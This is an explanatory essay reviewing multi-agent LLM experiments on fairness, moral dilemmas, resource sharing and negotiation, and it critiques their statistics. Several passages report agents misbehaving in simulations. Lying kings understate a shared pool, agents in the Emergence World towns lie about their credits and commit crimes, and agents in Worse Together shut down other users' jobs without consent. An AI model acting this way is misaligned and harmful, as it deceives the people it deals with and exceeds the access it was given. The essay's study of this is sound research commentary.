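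In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls proposed testing principles of justice by asking what rules people would choose for a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what class, race, sex, talents or religion they would have in it. They couldn't tailor the rules to their own advantage, so Rawls argued that the rules they agreed to would be fair. He thought they would demand equal basic liberties and fair opportunity, and would accept income inequalities only if these benefited the worst-off.

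Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, turned this thought experiment into a real one. Groups of five university students chose between four principles for distributing income:

- make the lowest income (the "floor") as high as possible
- make the average income as high as possible
- make the average as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a minimum
- make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes

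These principles can favour quite different societies. In the example below, the sizes of the five classes come from the experiment, but the incomes (in thousands of dollars) are invented.

| | Top 5% | Next 10% | Middle 50% | Next 25% | Bottom 10% | Average | Principle that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 25 | 14 | 8 | 21.8 | Highest average |
| B | 34 | 27 | 23 | 16 | 12 | 21.1 | Highest average with a minimum of 12 |
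| C | 22 | 21 | 20 | 17 | 11 | 18.6 | Highest average with a gap of at most 12 |
| D | 30 | 22 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 18.2 | Highest floor |

The result of the third principle depends heavily on where the minimum is set. With a minimum of 8, it selects society A, which would also be chosen if there were no minimum. Raising the minimum to 13 changes the choice to D, the society with the highest floor. Two groups that agree to guarantee a minimum could therefore still disagree about how much the poorest should get.

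According to Deck and colleagues, the students first ranked the principles on their own, took a test of their understanding and played four practice rounds. In each round a student picked a principle, and a random draw then placed the student in an income class. The experimenters paid the student one dollar for every 10,000 dollars of income and showed what the student would have earned under the other principles.

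Each group then talked for at least five minutes. All five students had to agree on one principle and confirm it in a secret ballot. The principle they chose determined their pay. The stakes were higher than before, and this time the students did not know the possible distributions in advance. If they failed to agree, a random draw determined their pay.

Of the 34 groups, 23 chose a guaranteed minimum and 7 failed to agree. Only one group chose to maximise the floor, the closest of the four principles to Rawls's own view.

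### The same task for agents

Deck and colleagues repeated the experiment with 33 groups of agents running on three Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite. The prompts told the agents to behave like college students. Instead of cash, the agents had a bank balance that was only a number in the prompt. They spoke one at a time in random order, for up to ten rounds by default, and voted by secret ballot. Deck and colleagues left out the test of understanding and did not let agents propose new principles.

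They then repeated the experiment with other models, and with Gemini agents whose personas were in three languages. The table shows how many groups agreed on each principle.

| Groups | Highest floor | Highest average | Average with a minimum | Average with a limited gap | No agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1 | 1 | 23 | 2 | 7 | 34 |
| Gemini | 0 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 3 | 33 |
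| Chinese models | 14 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 4 | 33 |
| US models | 4 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 6 | 33 |
| Gemini, English | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 4 | 34 |
| Gemini, Mandarin | 1 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 6 | 34 |
| Gemini, Spanish | 0 | 0 | 17 | 2 | 15 | 34 |

The Gemini groups chose a guaranteed minimum in 29 of 33 cases, and in 30 of 34 in the English-language run, so the finding seems stable for these models. The counts show which principle each group chose but not how high it set the minimum.

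Deck and colleagues conclude that groups of agents are more uniform than groups of students. The groups' choices are only weak evidence for this. Twenty-nine of 33 agent groups chose a guaranteed minimum, compared with 23 of 34 student groups. If both kinds of group were equally likely to choose it, a gap this large would still arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The individual rankings are better evidence, because the agents' rankings moved closer to the group's choice during the discussion than the students' did.

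There are two other reasons not to read much into the similarity between agents and students. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment is famous, so the models may have learned its result in training and repeated it. The agents also had nothing to lose, whereas a student who drew the lowest class went home with less money.

### Chinese and American models

The most striking difference in the table is that groups on Chinese models chose to maximise the floor in 14 of 33 cases, compared with 4 of 33 for groups on US models. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, a gap at least this large would arise about 1.2 per cent of the time if both sets of groups had the same tendency. So the choice of models very probably made a difference here.

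It is much less clear that the country did. The Chinese models were DeepSeek-V3.2 Experimental, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-Omni 30B, and the US models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast. The test above treats every group as a separate piece of evidence, but the groups came from only three models on each side. Measuring three French people and three Germans eleven times each would likewise give precise measurements but reveal little about which nation is taller.

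With each model counted as one observation, no difference between the three Chinese and three US models could have been statistically significant. Six models can be divided into two sets of three in 20 ways. Even if every Chinese model had favoured the floor more than every US model, a split that complete, in either direction, would occur by chance in 2 of those 20 cases, or 10 per cent, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold.

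Deck and colleagues do not give counts for each model, so a single model could account for most of the 14 groups. The sets of models also differ in more than nationality. Two of the three US models come from the same developer, and one of those is a coding model. Gemini is also American, and none of its 33 groups in the first run maximised the floor. Including the Gemini groups would widen the gap between the countries, but Google and xAI would then account for five of the six US models.

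Only 1 of 34 Gemini groups favoured the floor when their personas were in Mandarin, which suggests that the Chinese language itself does not explain why the Chinese models favoured it. The cause could still be the Chinese models' training data, how their developers trained them to answer, or their size.

The country averages are of little use to someone choosing a model. A company that wants its agents to protect the worst-off would need to know how individual models such as DeepSeek or GLM behave, and the pooled figures don't show this.

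### What changed in Spanish

Writing the personas in Spanish instead of English cut the number of groups that chose a guaranteed minimum from 30 to 17 out of 34. If language had no effect, a gap this large would occur only about 0.1 per cent of the time. The runs used the same Gemini models, so this comparison is cleaner than the one between countries.

However, the Spanish groups that reached agreement usually chose the same principle as the English groups, with 17 of 19 choosing a guaranteed minimum. The other 15 Spanish groups failed to agree, compared with four of the English groups. Deck and colleagues found that the Spanish-language agents started with more varied rankings and kept more of that variety throughout the discussion.

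It is hard to say whether this is worse. The students also failed to agree more often than the English-language agents, and an agent that keeps a considered view may be more useful on a committee than one that gives way. But if a group has to reach a decision, for example about a shared budget, a change of language that raises the failure rate from 12 to 44 per cent is a serious problem, and a developer who tested the agents only in English would miss it.

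### Why matching the majority does not make a choice just

How closely a model matches the students' choice does not by itself show whether the model chose correctly, because it takes a further argument to get from what people choose to what anyone ought to choose. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, points out that a discriminatory policy could have strong public support and still be unjust. Deck and colleagues make a similar point about studies that treat agreement with people as proof of ethical adequacy.

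The students are also a narrow sample, all from Poland, Canada and the United States, and about a third of their groups did not choose the majority's principle. The majority's choice can also change with the options. In *Decisions behind the veil*, participants could also choose fair equality of opportunity, another of Rawls's principles. They widely supported both this and utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the most total wellbeing, but they gave priority to utilitarianism.

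Philosophers disagree about what the veil implies. Neuman describes a result by the economist John Harsanyi, who assumed that a person behind the veil has an equal chance of becoming anyone and wants the highest expected wellbeing. Such a person would choose utilitarian rules, with no special priority for the worst-off.

Harsanyi's reasoning can even lead to a guaranteed minimum. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, society B in the example above has slightly higher expected wellbeing than society A, because extra money matters more to the poor. A vote for B therefore doesn't show whether the group cares about the poorest or its members are just cautious about their own prospects.

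Which model did best thus depends on one's theory of justice. By Rawls's standard, the 14 groups on Chinese models that maximised the floor came closest to the right answer, although their choices differed most from the students'. Someone who cares only about the highest average would prefer the two groups on US models that chose to maximise it.

A model's reasons are equally hard to infer from what it says. Neuman notes that a model that recommends redistribution might be applying Rawls's principle, maximising expected welfare, or giving the kind of answer its training rewarded. Neuman suggests experiments that could distinguish these possibilities. One is to tell the model in some runs that it has an equal chance of becoming each person, and in others only that it does not know who it will be. Another is to describe invented peoples, such as "Orins" and "Belans", with given incomes and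 health. If a model's decision changes only when familiar labels like "Black" and "white" replace the invented ones, it is responding to the labels rather than to anyone's circumstances.

### Moral dilemmas, alone and in groups

The NormCoRe counts record the groups' choices after discussion, so they don't show how much the discussion changed those choices. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) compared how the same models judged moral dilemmas alone and in groups. Earlier studies had found that people in groups are more willing to accept harm to one person for the benefit of many.

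The researchers used six models: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3 32B and QwQ. In the solo condition, a model read a dilemma, wrote an argument and rated how acceptable the decision was, from 1 to 7. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to reach a consensus. Each copy then wrote a private reflection with a final rating.

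Groups gave higher ratings in "personal" dilemmas, where someone harms another person directly, such as by pushing one person to their death to save five. Ratings did not change significantly in "impersonal" dilemmas, where someone causes harm indirectly, such as by flipping a switch.

Discussion shifted all six models toward higher ratings, but by different amounts. It multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 5.2 for Gemma 3, 3.4 for Qwen3, 2.2 for Llama 3.3, 2.0 for both QwQ and Qwen2.5, and 1.8 for GPT-4.1, whose shift was significant only in groups of three. The three Qwen models ranged from about 2.0 to 3.4, so knowing the developer would not be enough to predict the size of the shift.

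A sample discussion illustrates how this happens. In the dilemma, a parent in wartime must hand over one of two children for fatal experiments, or lose both. The first agent rated handing over one child at 2. The ratings rose to 5 by the fourth turn and 6 by the eighth, and the first agent's final private rating was 7. After the fourth turn, the agents mostly praised and repeated each other's points. They seem to have talked each other into a position more than they found better arguments, though this is only one example.

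The solo models answered once, while the groups had six rounds to reconsider. A single model might drift in the same way if it reread and revised its own answer six times, but the study did not test this. The group's prompt also included an instruction to seek consensus, which may have encouraged agents to follow whichever one moved first.

The reason the ratings rose is even less clear. Keshmirian and colleagues cite a study in which human groups became more utilitarian because they paid more attention to consequences. They argue that models differ from people and from one another. GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a moral rule when the benefit was large, whereas Llama 3.3 groups became more favourable even to some actions with worse overall outcomes.

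They also report that groups became more impartial, meaning more inclined to weigh everyone's interests equally. But their table of results by model shows that five of the six models were less impartial in groups, three of them significantly. It also shows that five of the six were more willing to cause harm in groups. Unless the signs in the table are reversed, most of the models became more accepting of harm without becoming more impartial.

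Discussion doesn't always lead groups to favour the many over the few. Keshmirian and colleagues mention a study in which people who discussed how to share limited resources moved towards distributions that benefited the worst-off. The effect of discussion may depend on whether the group is judging a sacrifice or dividing resources. Either way, testing a model alone is a poor guide to what several copies of it will decide together.

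### Negotiating over hospital beds

Both experiments so far asked agents for a judgement. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin instead had two agents divide simulated resources among eight hospital patients. The standard version had three intensive-care beds, two ventilators, three surgical slots, and limited amounts of nursing time and two medicines. The agents exchanged proposals and reasons for three rounds.

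One agent received passages from a philosopher's work, such as Mill on utilitarianism or Rawls on justice. Its counterpart was either neutral or had instructions to favour white, male, young, wealthy patients and citizens. The experiment included 600 debates, one for each combination of 50 sets of patients, six ethical theories and two kinds of counterpart.

The main claim is that the two agents together reached allocations that met standards of fairness neither would have met alone. This is plausible, since each agent can notice a patient whom the other has neglected. In one debate, the biased agent at first gave nothing to four patients. The other agent kept arguing for them, and by the last round the biased agent offered at least one of them a little medicine and nursing, though still no surgery.

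The published scores do not really test the claim, however. They rate each agent's final proposal separately, and they include neither a joint allocation nor a score for an agent working alone. The two final proposals often differed widely. One measure is the share of needs met for the patient whose needs are least well met. On this measure, agents with Rawls's text averaged 0.593 when facing a biased counterpart, while the counterpart averaged 0.061. If the hospital had to adopt one of the two proposals, how well the worst-off patient fared would depend heavily on which one it chose.

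Biased agents also influenced the agent with Rawls's text. Its proposals averaged 0.668 when it debated a neutral agent, and were somewhat worse for the worst-off patient when it debated a biased one. In one debate that the researchers set out in full, this score fell from 0.50 in the first agent's opening proposal to 0.25 at the end. Both agents had also promised more of one medicine than the hospital had. The researchers present this as a case where debate failed.

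The measure is rough because it counts a need as met if the patient receives any amount of the resource, so one hour of nursing scores the same as twenty. It is still a useful check on whether agents apply the principles they argue for. An agent with Rawls's text should protect the worst-off patient best, but against a neutral counterpart it scored 0.668, lower than the 0.743 scored by an agent with a text by Derek Parfit, who argued for giving extra weight to benefits for the worse-off. This is also a reason for caution about the NormCoRe results, because agents there only had to agree on a principle, not divide anything by it.

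Chaki and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to Arrow's impossibility theorem. Under this theorem, no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings. But the theorem doesn't imply that any particular pair of agents must disagree. Pairs with a neutral agent typically ended up with nearly identical proposals, and the biased agents held out because they were instructed to be biased.

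The experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, but the results are not broken down by model, so they don't show whether one argued harder for neglected patients or gave in more easily to a biased counterpart. A hospital choosing between the two would most need to know this.

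## Simulated societies that share resources over many rounds

The agents in the hospital experiment divided a fixed stock of beds and medicines, but many shared resources change with use. Fish breed, grass grows back, and money that one team spends from a shared budget is no longer available to the others. Each agent's use today therefore limits what all the agents can take tomorrow, so a slight difference between two models could matter far more over a simulated year than in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma.

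### Fishing from a shared lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested resource sharing with a simulation called GovSim. Five agents, all running on the same model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, learn what the others caught, and then talk. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the lake never recovers. In two other versions with the same arithmetic, the agents are shepherds sharing a pasture or factory owners polluting a river.

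Together the agents can catch 50 tons a month, or 10 each, for all 12 months of the simulation. They know the rules, and the prompts encourage neither greed nor restraint. The researchers ran each model five times in each of the three versions. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months (of 15) | Average months survived | Gini of total catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 9.3 | 0.06 |
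| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 6.9 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 6.6 | 0.06 |
| Qwen 110B | 3 | 4.5 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 3.9 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 | 1.0 | 0.09 |

No model sustained the resource in every run. GPT-4o succeeded in only one more run than Claude 3 Opus, so their order means little, but both did better than Claude 3 Haiku by too much to be explained by chance. The Gini coefficients hardly differ between models. Llama 3 70B agents emptied the lake in the first month but still shared the catch about as equally as the Claude 3 Opus agents.

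Most of these failures seem to come from a lack of competence. Models that had to choose a sustainable harvest on their own did so at most 30 per cent of the time, and those that did better on this test lasted longer in the simulation. Average survival rose by four months when the researchers told each agent how much everyone could take before the resource shrank. That hint does the calculation for the agents, but it may also have changed their disposition by leading them to imagine everyone acting as they do.

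### How one extra ton empties the lake

Catching slightly too many fish each month causes a shortage that compounds, because the missing fish would also have bred. If the agents together catch e tons too many each month, the lake is 2e tons short after one month, 6e after two and 14e after three. The shortage after n months is 2e(2ⁿ − 1) tons, a formula that holds until there are too few fish left to catch. The table applies this to four groups that never change their habits.

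| Monthly catch | Fish at the start of months 1, 2, 3, ... | Total catch in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| All five take 9 tons | 100, 100, 100, ... | 540 |
| All five take 10 tons | 100, 100, 100, ... | 600 |
| One takes 11 tons, four take 10 | 100, 98, 94, 86, 70, 38, 0 | 293 |
| All five take 11 tons | 100, 90, 70, 30, 0 | 195 |

A single agent that takes one ton too many each month empties the lake in the sixth month. Taking too little reduces the catch much less, because the lake cannot hold more than 100 tons anyway. Two models whose agents typically take 9 and 11 tons each would look much alike in a one-month test, yet over a year the group taking 9 tons would catch almost three times as much as the group taking 11.

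Real groups of agents can correct themselves because they see the lake shrink and can discuss it. Without the monthly discussion, agents overused the resource by 22 per cent. Piatti and colleagues also added a selfish newcomer to established groups of GPT-4o agents. The number of groups that lasted the full year fell from 8 to 5 out of 15, which could be due to chance. The Gini coefficient rose from 0.06 to 0.28. In one run, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

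### Strategies handed down in the donor game

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (December 2024), Vallinder and Hughes asked whether a society of agents could learn to cooperate over generations. Each of 12 agents starts with 10 units of a resource. In every round the agents form random pairs, and one agent in each pair, the donor, decides how much to give the other. The recipient gets twice that amount. Agents alternate between the two roles for 12 rounds and never have the same partner twice.

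A donor therefore cannot expect its partner to repay it, but it may still gain from a good reputation, because the next donor it meets sees what share it gave last time. That donor also sees how the recipient of that donation had behaved before receiving it, in a record that goes back up to three rounds. An agent can use this information to withhold donations from those who gave little.

Each agent writes a one-sentence strategy before the first round. After the last round, the richer half of the agents survive into the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and write modified versions, and the cycle repeats for ten generations. The models never change, so agents pass on what they learn only as text. An agent can easily finish in the richer half by keeping its units, so generosity dies out unless other agents refuse to reward stingy ones.

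Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents grew richer over the generations, those of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little, and those of GPT-4o agents became slightly poorer. Planned giving followed the same pattern. One Claude agent in the first generation planned to start by giving 40 per cent, and one in the tenth planned to start with 62 per cent. One GPT-4o agent in the first generation planned to start with 20 per cent, and one in the tenth with 6 per cent.

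The effects of generosity compound here, as those of overfishing do in the lake. The rules imply that agents that always gave 44 per cent would finish a generation with about 240 units on average, compared with about 550 if they always gave 54 per cent. If all agents gave everything, the average would be 30,720.

Runs of the same model also differed widely. Vallinder and Hughes write that Claude "reliably" produces cooperative communities, but two of its five societies did not become cooperative. First-generation agents gave an average of 44 and 47 per cent in those two societies, and 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the other three. The researchers suggest that a society needs a certain level of initial generosity to become cooperative. This is plausible, but even if initial generosity made no difference, there would be a one in ten chance that the two societies that failed out of five were also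 the two that started least generous.

Success counts alone are also weak evidence of a difference between the models. Claude succeeded in three of five runs and GPT-4o in none of five, a difference that would arise by chance about 17 per cent of the time. The wealth data are stronger evidence, since all five GPT-4o societies declined.

In a second version of the game, donors could punish recipients by giving up some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters, which made their societies much poorer. Claude societies became richer on average, although their agents punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. The threat of punishment alone may have kept agents generous, or the gain may be due to the wide variation between Claude's runs.

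### Norms in a lake without a formula

Agents in both experiments knew exactly how their choices produced gains, and a model may have learned how to play such games from its training data. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* therefore simulates a lake where the agents have to work out from experience how their choices produce gains. Ten villagers choose how much effort to put into fishing, from 0 to 1. They see one another's effort and total gains, can fine a villager who breaks the norm, and vote on a shared policy written in ordinary words. Each must eat every day, and a run ends when the fish run out or the first villager starves.

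The team tested seven models with ten runs per condition and stopped each run after 50 rounds. Some villages started with altruistic mottos, such as preserving the lake for future generations, and others with selfish ones. When the fish bred quickly, the choice of model explained 28 per cent of the variation in survival time and the starting mottos only 2 per cent. Villages on DeepSeek-R1 often reached round 50 and lasted significantly longer than villages on any of the other six models. Villages on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds.

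In the lake where fish bred slowly, the choice of model accounted for just 6 per cent of the variation, and only one pair of models differed significantly. The researchers warn that the choice of model can bias a society's norms, but the evidence for this is weak in the slow-breeding lake and good only in the other setting.

Even in the richer lake, the kind of bias is unclear. The prompts asked for a single number with no explanation, so GPT-4o had to answer at once, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, worked through the problem first. DeepSeek's advantage may therefore come from more thinking and have little to do with its values. The researchers call GPT-4o conservative and say that it hardly changed its effort target. Yet in the sample of policies they print, GPT-4o's target fell from 1.0 to 0.9, 0.8 and then 0.6, a level DeepSeek had already reached by round 10.

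Some simulated villages that ran on smaller models and started with altruistic mottos fished so little that villagers starved. A model that always takes less than its share is therefore not a safe choice for every group.

### Bosses and kings

The agents in these simulations all had the same rights, but Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one agent more power than the rest. Four agents share a pool of 120 dollars for 12 rounds. Each may take up to 30 dollars per round, and whatever they leave doubles, up to a maximum of 120. Taking 3 dollars earns an agent 1 point but lowers every agent's share of the remainder, including the taker's, by 0.75 points, so the taker gains 0.25 points and the group loses 2.

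In the "boss" version, one agent moves last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also moves last and may take everything that is left. In the final version, the king also tells the others the size of the pool and may lie about it. Borah ran each of eleven models five times in each version, with the same model in all four roles. For six of the models, the table shows how many of the five societies lasted all 12 rounds.

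| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five of these six models look identical when all the agents are equals. A company that tested only societies of equals would have no reason to prefer GPT-4o to GPT-5, although their societies had opposite outcomes under a king. Kings that could lie did so in 108 of 115 rounds, usually by understating the size of the pool so that the others would take less.

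Lack of ability does not explain these failures, though it largely explained those in GovSim. GPT-4o Mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 test questions, yet its societies collapsed in the first round under a king who took almost everything. Across the six models, the larger the share the powerful agent took, the sooner the pool collapsed. When Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral letters for GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, the results hardly changed, so the models were apparently not just acting out a familiar story.

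Borah finds GPT-4o closest to human behaviour because its kings took an average of 17.40 dollars in the first round, compared with 18.16 for 19 human kings in an earlier laboratory experiment. But GPT-4o's kings had a selfish reason to hold back, because they had eleven more rounds to play, while the humans played only one. In the surviving run that Borah plots, the GPT-4o king took little until the last round and then took a large share, which resembles the last-round defections in the short games.

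Five runs are enough to distinguish 5 successes from 0, but not 2 from 0, a gap that would arise by chance 44 per cent of the time. The evidence may be weaker still, because five nearly identical runs provide little more evidence than one. Borah set the temperature to zero, so runs could vary little, and all five Llama societies under a king collapsed after exactly two rounds with the same earnings.

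### A town economy

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) handled this problem better. They placed 100 agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal, where the agents work shifts, buy food, and run some of the 762 businesses. The software tracks every rupee. They compared Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b by running each model on the same nine starting set-ups for two simulated weeks.

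Under gpt-oss, the Gini coefficient of wealth was 5.8 per cent higher (about 0.71 instead of 0.67), and the wealth of the median agent was 23 per cent lower. The share of agents who moved to a different fifth of the wealth ranking rose from about 21 to 34 per cent. For each measure, all nine matched pairs differed in the same direction, which gives a p-value of 0.004, the smallest possible with nine pairs. Removing the agents' memory instead had no detectable effect on inequality or wealth, though this test had only six pairs.

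The choice of model clearly changed the town's economy, but perhaps because the models differed in competence rather than disposition. Economic actions failed more than twice as often under gpt-oss as under Qwen. gpt-oss also reached its answer-length limit in 27 per cent of calls, compared with 15 per cent for Qwen. A third model, from Mistral, made so many technical errors that none of its runs got past the first few hours.

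Money also circulated very slowly. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, and almost two weeks later the agents still held 96.7 per cent of it, whereas people typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall. When many more tourists came, business revenue rose to 4.6 times its former level, but wages stayed flat.

In a single 26-week run with Qwen, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.67 to 0.64, and agents' starting wealth became a weaker predictor of their final wealth. The researchers ran gpt-oss for only two weeks, so the gap between the models might widen or close over a longer period.

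### Five virtual worlds

*Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, November 2026) describes virtual worlds in which some models built stable communities and others destroyed theirs. The news article is based on *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Emergence AI. Ten agents live for 15 days in a town with more than 40 places and over 120 possible actions. They need energy to survive, and they can pass laws with 70 per cent of the vote. The rules forbid theft, violence and arson, but the software lets the agents commit all three.

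In four of the worlds, all agents ran on one model. The fifth had three Gemini, three Grok, two GPT and two Claude agents.

| World | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution | Gini of credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | 0.51 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 | none left |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | none left |
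| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 15 | 0.59 |

The Grok agents all died within four days. The GPT-5 Mini agents were peaceful but did too little to survive, and according to Yetman they died within a week.

These contrasts come from one run per world. Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times, without saying how many, and reported the run they considered representative. They write that the broad pattern held across the repeats while the numbers varied, and they make no statistical claims about which model is better. A reader can reasonably conclude that these Grok and Claude agents tend to produce very different towns, but can't tell whether Gemini agents usually commit 300 crimes or 1,000.

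The researchers also suggest that one could predict early how a world will turn out, because the worlds had visibly diverged within the first week. But only one run of each world was published, so this pattern was identified in hindsight. A proper test would predict the outcomes of new runs from their first few days.

Agents in the Claude world behaved less well than their crime record suggests. They told others that they had no credits left and needed a gift when records showed they still had some. The researchers verified 18 such lies, the most in any world. They verified four in the Grok world, which lasted only four days, so both worlds averaged about one verified lie per day. Claude's agents also cast 98 per cent of their votes in favour of proposals, which the researchers classify as rubber-stamping.

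The Gini coefficient for the mixed world covers only its three survivors. The maximum for three agents is 0.67, so the value of 0.59 means that one survivor held nearly everything.

The mixed world also provides the evidence for what the researchers call normative drift, in which agents pick up the habits of those around them. Grok agents broke the rules in 0.4 per cent of their actions there, compared with 4.6 per cent when they lived only with other Grok agents. Claude agents went from no crimes to three, as news reports stressed, but one agent committed all three, and the two Claude agents took 8,168 actions between them. Agents running the same model also differed greatly. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes, while the third committed three. With differences that large between individual agents, two or three per model are too few to show that the surrounding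 agents change how an agent behaves.

### One agent for each person, or one for all

Agents that share a resource often work for different people, but one agent could serve them all. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared these two arrangements in 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each, which makes this the best-supported experiment of the group. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. In others, patients compete for appointments at a full clinic, friends place a group order, or programmers try to get their fixes into a release.

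Separate agents did worse than a single agent serving everyone in all four settings, even when they could message each other. In the computing-budget setting, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent for a single Opus 5 agent. For the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 per cent. Replacing a team of Sonnet agents with a single Sonnet agent therefore helped about as much as replacing it with a team of Opus agents.

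Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of 4 to 10 per cent in teams of 16, and the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents fell from 82 to 25 per cent. The agents also spent much of the budget on jobs they never finished.

GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 4 to 7 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so about 0.6 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Opus 5 also spread results more evenly among the users than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models. However, runs with such interference usually produced more total value, so a buyer who looked only at the group's output might choose models that interfere with other users' jobs. A Claude model judged whether there was consent, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones, so the results that favor Claude should be treated with some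 caution.

At the clinic, each urgent patient needed a slot that a routine patient already held. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents succeeded 57 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for a single agent. The gap was smaller for Opus 5, at 70 per cent for teams and 85 per cent for a single agent. Opus agents often had all the facts but put urgent patients at risk by booking them for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment.

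Better instructions removed this gap. Once the prompt told agents not to put off urgent patients, to act on information from relatives and to book before ending the call, Opus 5 teams succeeded 95 per cent of the time across all the clinic scenarios, and the success rate of Sonnet 5 teams rose from 65 to 92 per cent. Both kinds of team did better than their single-agent counterparts.

Changing the agents' prompts or software can sometimes improve results without changing the model. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents on OpenAI's Sol completed 6 of 8 jobs on average, and 7.25 when each agent saw a different number in its prompt, though the same change did not help Claude Haiku. In the group orders, one person's agent often placed the order before reading a message about what someone else wanted. Paliskara and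 colleagues reran the failed orders with software that blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers reran the orders unchanged.

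## Markets in which agents bargain for people

When each person has their own agent, as in the experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, some people will have a better agent than others. This could matter a lot in a market, because one side often gains at the other's expense. Most tests of this effect use invented goods, but in December 2025 Anthropic had its Claude models buy and sell its employees' actual belongings.

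### A larger total or a larger share

A strong negotiator can help the person it represents by finding a deal worth more to the two sides combined, or by claiming a larger share of the deal's value. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from business-school negotiation exercises, measures these separately. Each side's surplus is the deal's value to it minus what it would get if the talks failed. The two surpluses add up to the "total pie", and a side's "pie share" is its surplus divided by that total.

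Suppose a web designer and a customer reach a deal that leaves each 40 dollars better off than if they had walked away. The table shows what might happen if the designer switched to a stronger agent.

| What the stronger agent changes | Total gain | Designer's share | Designer gains | Customer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 50% | 40 | 40 |
| The total | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| The share | 80 | 70% | 56 | 24 |
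| Both | 100 | 70% | 70 | 30 |

In the last row, the customer ends up 10 dollars worse off than before, although the deal as a whole is worth more. Any deal over price alone has the same total value, so a stronger agent can change only how that value is split. If the two sides also negotiate over the delivery date or the number of revisions, they can raise the total by giving each side what it cares about most.

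### A week of trading at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each had a budget of 100 dollars, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for their purchases and sales. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without checking back with the people they represented.

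Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time, with the same people and the same goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had a 50 per cent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. People handed over the goods afterwards in only one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents closed 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars.

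Because Opus was assigned at random, this is stronger evidence than a survey of people who already use agents. In such a survey, someone who pays for a better model may also own better things or know more about prices. The repeated markets also let Anthropic compare the same person, and often the same item, under both models.

### What the better model was worth

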